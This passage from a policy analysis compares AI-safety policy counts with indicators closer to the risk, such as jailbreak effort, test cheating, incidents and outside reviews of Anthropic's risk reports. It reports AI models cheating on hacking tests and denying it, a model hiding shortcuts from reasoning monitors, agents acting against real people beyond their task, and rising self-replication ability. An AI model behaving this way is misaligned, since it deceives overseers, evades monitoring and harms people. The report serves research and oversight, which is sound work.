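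California's path to SB 53 could support either hypothesis. After the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, voluntary frameworks may have made a law possible by giving both sides something to agree on. They may also have let the state settle for less than it would otherwise have required. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's complaint that Anthropic had used its commitments to argue for voluntary measures supports the second reading.

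### Signs that declarations are replacing rules

International support for the sequence weakened after Seoul. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the final declaration. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned there against excessive regulation. The British government objected that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security. Britain's refusal is therefore poor evidence that it had turned against safety rules, but a count of signatures would not distinguish the two refusals.

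The United States did sign the declaration at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, but that text relied on voluntary initiatives. A count would show American support returning, even though the government had accepted no new duty. The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, neither of which can bind states. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law more than catastrophic risk.

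Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that safety discussions in the United States had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". The Trump administration has promoted voluntary testing and the White House accord while preparing to challenge state AI laws in court. This resembles the rivalry that Shaffer and Pollack describe between countries, but here it is between the federal government and US states.

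The federal restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 do not fit either hypothesis well. They were binding, but the government imposed them within days of an alarm about one model, probably under an existing export control law rather than any summit declaration or company framework. If alarm over a single model can lead to binding orders this quickly, declarations may not be the main route to binding rules on AI.

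### How far the evidence supports causation

The documents give good reason to think that voluntary texts shaped the content of the state laws. Without that influence, legislators might still have regulated frontier AI, but they would have been less likely to do so by requiring a published framework with thresholds and safeguards. They could have chosen licensing, strict liability or mandatory government testing instead.

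There is much less evidence that the voluntary texts caused legislators to act at all. Rapid advances in AI could have prompted the summits, the company frameworks and the laws, much as Bhopal may have led to both the pesticide code and the treaty. The California Legislature cited these advances as a reason for SB 53. The voluntary phase could also have sped up the laws by making them less controversial, or delayed them by making them seem less urgent. Nobody has measured which effect was larger.

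The lack of a global treaty on severe AI risk is not yet strong evidence against the hypothesis that nonbinding declarations lead to binding rules. Seven years after the FAO's first code, governments were still only considering a binding version. AI has been on a similar path for seven years if counted from the OECD principles, or three if counted from the Bletchley Declaration. But a process that takes 19 years may be too slow for AI even if it eventually succeeds.

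A causal link would be more convincing if drafts or interviews showed that legislators acted, or dropped their opposition, because frameworks already existed. It would also be more convincing if governments that signed the declarations passed frontier AI laws sooner than similar governments that did not sign. It would be most informative if the US Congress or the Chinese government made the demanding part of the Seoul text binding and had an outside body judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. Another state law modelled on California's would add little evidence.

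The rival hypothesis would gain the most support if Congress overrode the state laws and left the White House accord in their place. Voluntary promises would then have outlasted the binding rules they were supposed to lead to. It would count against both hypotheses if governments that had never joined a summit or signed a declaration adopted similar laws just as quickly, because the declarations would then probably have made little difference.

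## Measurements closer to the risk itself

Laws, pledges and declarations are several steps away from the harms that worry people. An outcome-proximal indicator is a measurement of developers or AI systems with few steps between it and the harm, such as how long an expert needs to trick a model into helping with a biological weapon. These indicators can also mislead, and some of the most useful ones are not yet collected regularly.

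### What a good indicator needs

| Criterion | What to ask | How a count of AI laws does |
|---|---|---|
| Few steps from harm | How much else has to go right before a good reading means less harm? | Badly |
| Coverage | Does it include the least careful developers that could cause severe harm? | Badly, since it covers places rather than developers |
| Possibility of bad news | Would it get worse if risk rose? | Badly |
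| Outside verification | Can somebody other than the developer check it? | Well |
| Timeliness | Does it change soon enough for people to act? | Partly, since duties often begin a year or more after a law passes |

A cumulative count of laws almost never falls, so it can rarely show a setback. It will rise whether or not risk is falling, so the rise is close to worthless as evidence of progress.

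The criteria often conflict. Counting deaths from AI-assisted attacks would measure the harm directly, but the count would come too late to prevent them. A developer's internal data can give early warning, but outsiders usually can't check it. Anyone tracking the risk therefore needs several indicators with different weaknesses.

An indicator should also be able to change somebody's decision. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British AI Security Institute, summarises advice from the institute's French counterpart that evaluators with limited resources should first establish which decision their work will inform and which results would change it. It is hard to think of a decision about a model that would change because a country had passed 30 AI laws instead of 25.

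### The share of developers under enforceable duties

The indicator most similar to a count of laws is the share of frontier models, or of the computing power behind them, that is subject to duties a regulator can enforce. No established figure exists, but the share has almost certainly risen. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers that August.

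A coverage figure would depend heavily on whether it counted developers or computing power. If eight of ten frontier developers had enforceable duties and those eight owned 95% of the computing power, coverage would be 80% by the first measure and 95% by the second. Either figure could be falsely reassuring about a weakest-link risk, because the two developers outside the rules could matter more than the other eight.

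Coverage also doesn't measure how strict the duties are. A developer in California counts as covered even if the framework it wrote for itself allows a dangerous release. And the EU's rules apply to models that companies offer on its market, so a measure based on them could miss a powerful model that a company uses only internally.

### Testing by outsiders before release

Another candidate is the share of major releases that independent experts test beforehand. This is closer to the harm because testers can find faults while there is still time to fix them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But AISI relies on companies' goodwill for access.

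The share has no established figure either, and events in autumn 2026 show how quickly it could change. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) summarises a Telegraph report that the administration reversed this in October. No law changed in either country, and both institutes existed throughout.

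If the September reports are right, British testers saw none of these three models before release, but the share seen by at least one government could have been 100%. That 100% would be less reassuring if the American testers were not fully independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House had asked officials at the US testing centre to report informally to one of its offices. Outsiders also can't easily judge what the American tests involve, because the White House had not published its testing framework when CBS News looked into it in September.

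A simple share would also count an afternoon of testing the same as two months. A more useful measure would record how long testers had, whether they could test the model without its safeguards, and whether the developer changed anything as a result.

### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

AISI's experts pose as attackers and measure how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. The experts got past the first model's protections against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second model took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique.

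This is some of the best evidence that AI developers have reduced a severe risk. The measurement is close to the harm, an outside body made it, and it could have shown no improvement. Anthropic reports that safeguards were stronger still in June 2026, when testers found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 before its launch, though Amazon later found a narrower one.

The 40-fold improvement is not typical, though. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. Basic, widely known methods still worked on some recent models, and safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests unrelated to biological weapons.

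More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. Resistance to attack is therefore a better sign of a developer's care than most measures, since a company can't improve it just by building a more capable model.

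An average across developers could still mislead. In the following invented example, four developers greatly improve their safeguards and a fifth does nothing.

| Time an expert needs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each of four developers | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Fifth developer | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Average | 50 minutes | About 8 hours |
| An attacker who can choose any model | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

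A good version of this indicator would therefore report the shortest time among all models that are capable enough to help an attacker.

The hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak are also only a rough guide to how well safeguards stop real attackers. A novice would probably need far longer to find one, but could copy a published jailbreak in almost no time. Even if a jailbreak gets a model to answer a dangerous question, the answer may be wrong, or a novice may not be able to use it.

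### Cheating and unauthorised action in tests

Testers also record how often models deceive them, cheat or take unauthorised actions. In July 2026, AISI reported on its tests of five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

It is bad news that all five models cheated at least once, but this reveals less than it seems to about how often models cheat. Suppose each model cheats on only 1% of tasks and testers give each one 300 tasks. The chance that a given model cheats at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and the chance that all five do is about 78%. Giving each model more tasks would raise both figures even if the models stayed the same. The share of tasks on which a model cheats would be easier to compare over time, as long as the tasks made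 cheating equally tempting.

A falling rate can also be misleading, because a model might get better at hiding what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Somebody who measured misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google discovered the problem because it could also check what the model had done.

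The same difficulty affects tests for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no case of a model reasoning about doing this unprompted. AISI accepts that models could have done it in ways its monitoring tools can't detect.

Tests like these can also be dangerous to run. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most testing around the end of September.

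The incident is itself evidence about the risk, and it came from an institute with good reason to be careful. The institute also lost some weeks of readings because of it. Under the new restrictions, an agent has less access to the internet and so may show less of what it could do in a real attack.

### Protection of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without its safeguards, so security against theft matters as much as resistance to jailbreaks. The best measurement would come from outside experts who tried to steal the weights and reported how far they got. Such results are not regularly made public. Wang and colleagues scored companies on protecting weights, but the scores mainly reflect what the companies disclosed.

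Publishing more detail could help thieves, but a developer could let an auditor confirm that it meets a named standard without publishing how. Outsiders have already tested some internal controls. METR lists exercises in which it attacked the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor AI agents inside their companies.

Even a perfect score would have limited value if similar models were free to download. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays that small, keeping a leading model's weights secret delays wider access to its hacking abilities by about half a year. That may still be enough time for defenders to fix many flaws.

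### Recorded incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Before 2022, the yearly figure was always under 100.

Human editors select the cases, mostly from journalism and academic work, so the database favours English-language news and prominent events. They also keep adding cases from earlier years, so both totals may change. The OECD runs a broader monitor that automatically collects incidents from news reports in several languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly total up to then. Both sources show a sharp rise, but both depend on what the press covers.

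The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of AI use × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

A 55% rise could therefore come from quite different changes.

| What happened | AI use | Incidents per use | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI became more harmful | No change | Up 55% | No change |
| People used AI more | Up 55% | No change | No change |
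| Reporting improved | No change | No change | Up 55% |
| AI became safer, but use grew faster | Doubled | Down 22% | No change |

The second and fourth rows are bad news for someone interested in total harm, because more people suffer harm even if each use is no more dangerous. The fourth row is good news for someone who wants to know whether developers have become more careful, but the raw count can't distinguish it from the second.

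The database also shares a problem with lists of laws, because it counts each incident once. Stanford HAI's examples from 2025 include a chatbot that praised Hitler, romance scams that used deepfakes of a Chinese actor, and fake websites for a bankrupt fabric shop. These incidents harmed people, but they are little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Near misses involving dangerous capabilities would be more informative, but few countries have a stable system for reporting them.

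Stanford HAI also ran a survey with the consultancy McKinsey that measured policies and incidents in the same businesses. Between 2024 and 2025, the share with no policies on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11%, while the share that had experienced an AI incident stayed at 8%. Among businesses that had experienced incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, and fewer rated their incident response as excellent. Policies therefore became much more common, but outcomes did not improve. This doesn't show that the policies failed, because they may have helped staff notice more incidents, and the businesses were probably using more AI.

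### What developers disclose about themselves

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its own agents misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June. These cases are more relevant to severe risk than most entries in the public databases because they involve a frontier developer's systems.

The count of nineteen is a poor basis for comparing companies, because a developer would score zero whether it never looked for such cases or looked and published nothing. Treating the count as a measure of danger would punish OpenAI for being open and give other companies a reason to keep quiet. The delay of several months also limits the count's use as a warning.

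Anthropic's disclosures show that bad news can be useful. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers dangers from misaligned models, weapons and automated research. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the main changes since the previous edition. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months, which led it to revise its earlier assessment of risks from known chemical and biological weapons.

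During those months, both Anthropic and any outsider who relied on the classifiers' existence would have overestimated how well they worked. The disclosure is credible because it was embarrassing, and it gives other developers a reason to check for similar gaps.

Overall, disclosure has not clearly improved. The average score on an index of how open developers are about their models rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Most leading developers reported results on common capability tests, but few did so on common safety tests.

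### What outside access adds

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports three times in 2026, with different amounts of access. These reviews are the clearest evidence that self-reporting is not enough.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but found that the evidence in the report did not support it. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

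The reviewers of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August report saw only the company's internal version. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of their review, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It did not use the veto or remove anything.

METR had much deeper access when it studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster progress is a risk indicator because it leaves less time to develop safeguards and write rules. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic provided internal metrics on its training runs, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff from August 12 to October 29. METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

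According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public August report described a significant speed-up, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that describing this as roughly 2 would have been more informative than describing it as less than 2.

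The difference mattered because of a threshold in Anthropic's policy. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10, it said in an amended securities filing that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models.

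Access to unreleased models also changed the estimate. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data from public models alone could be explained by one jump and otherwise no change in pace. Adding the newest internal models makes the data much harder to explain that way and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

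The estimate is still very uncertain. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR made a subjective judgement that roughly 80% of the increase was due to AI.

Readers also have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. The concern is reasonable, since publishing that evidence could make the race more dangerous. A regulator with the right to see the full version could check METR's conclusions without that risk.

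If the central estimate is right, faster improvement in models also affects how useful a new law is. New York's law on frontier developers takes effect about a year after the governor signed it. At twice the old rate, models would improve as much in that year as they previously did in two.

This kind of assessment does well on every criterion except coverage. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. They include the four highest-ranked companies in the Future of Life Institute's index and none of the three that failed it.

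### Pairing a measure of risk with a measure of control

Risk can rise even as safeguards improve, if models become dangerous faster. Campos and colleagues (2025), whose proposal SaferAI later used to score company frameworks, therefore recommend setting two kinds of indicator together. Stelling and colleagues explain that a key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model could be, and a key control indicator measures how well the precautions work. When the risk indicator crosses a threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching level, and the developer should pause if it can't.

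The matching level comes from a model of how harm would occur and from how much risk the developer is willing to accept. In a very simple version, with *n* serious attackers a year,

yearly risk ≈ *n* × *b* × *s*

where *b* is the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards and *s* is the chance that an attack then succeeds with the model's help. The invented example below assumes 20 attackers and a maximum acceptable risk of 0.1% a year.

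| | Current model | Next model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk indicator: chance that an assisted attack succeeds (*s*) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Control indicator: chance of getting past the safeguards (*b*) | 5% | 1% |
| Yearly risk | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Highest acceptable value of *b* | 5% | 0.5% |

The next model is ten times as dangerous without safeguards, and its safeguards are five times as good, so the risk doubles. A chart of safeguards alone would still show impressive progress. To keep the risk at 0.1%, the developer would have to reduce *b* to 0.5% before release.

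Real frameworks rarely contain complete pairs. Companies tend to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. None of the frameworks defines an acceptable level of risk well, and without that definition nobody can work out what the matching level should be. The published evidence allows some rough pairs, although nobody has agreed on the thresholds.

| Harm | Evidence about risk | Evidence about control |
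|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | With a model's help, non-experts had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with using only the internet | Experts needed over 7 hours to defeat one model's safeguards in 2025, but much less for some others |
| Cyberattacks | GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest hacking test by December 2026 | In 2025, safeguards outside biology were often much easier to defeat |
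| Loss of control | The best models' success rate on a set of self-replication tests rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025 | Frameworks mostly describe research that companies still have to do |

Kovacs (2026) reports the hacking result in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. A year earlier, AISI had reported that models could often complete the first of nine stages in one of its simulated networks but had little success with the next two. Risk indicators like this can therefore go out of date within a year, because the hardest available test can't measure further improvement once models pass it.

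The biological pair of indicators is the most encouraging, at least for the best-protected models. For loss of control, capability has risen quickly, and there is almost no control indicator to compare it with. However, the self-replication tests are simplified, and AISI considered models at the time unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

### The year 2026 by both kinds of measure

By policy counts, 2026 was a fairly ordinary year, with slightly slower lawmaking in the states and a few notable additions. The other indicators changed much more, mostly in worrying ways, although safeguards on some leading models improved. "No established figure" marks measures for which nobody appears to publish regular numbers.

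| Measure | Reading for 2026, or the latest available | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy counts** | | |
| State AI laws by July 1 | 109, down from 121 a year earlier | Slightly slower lawmaking |
| States with laws on frontier developers | 3, up from 2 | Progress |
| Companies signing the White House accord | 6 | Progress |
| Members of the international network of institutes | 10, the same as in 2024 | No change |
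| **Indicators closer to the risk** | | |
| Share of frontier models or computing power under enforceable duties | No established figure | Probably higher than in 2025 |
| Share of major releases tested by outsiders beforehand | No established figure; reports of lost British access in September, restored in October | Unclear, and easily reversed |
| Effort needed to defeat safeguards | Over 7 hours for one model in 2025; no universal jailbreak found in Fable 5 before its launch | Better for the best-protected models, little change for some others |
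| Cheating in tests | 5 of 5 models | Bad, but the trend is unknown |
| Security of model weights | No established figure | Unknown |
| Recorded incidents | 362 in 2025, up from 233; no full-year figure for 2026 yet | More harm, more use or better reporting |
| Developers' own disclosures | 19 cases from OpenAI; Anthropic's misalignment risk raised to "low" | More bad news, and more openness at two companies |
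| Pace of AI progress at Anthropic | About twice the earlier rate | Less time to prepare |
| Hacking ability | AISI's hardest test beaten | Greater danger if safeguards fail |
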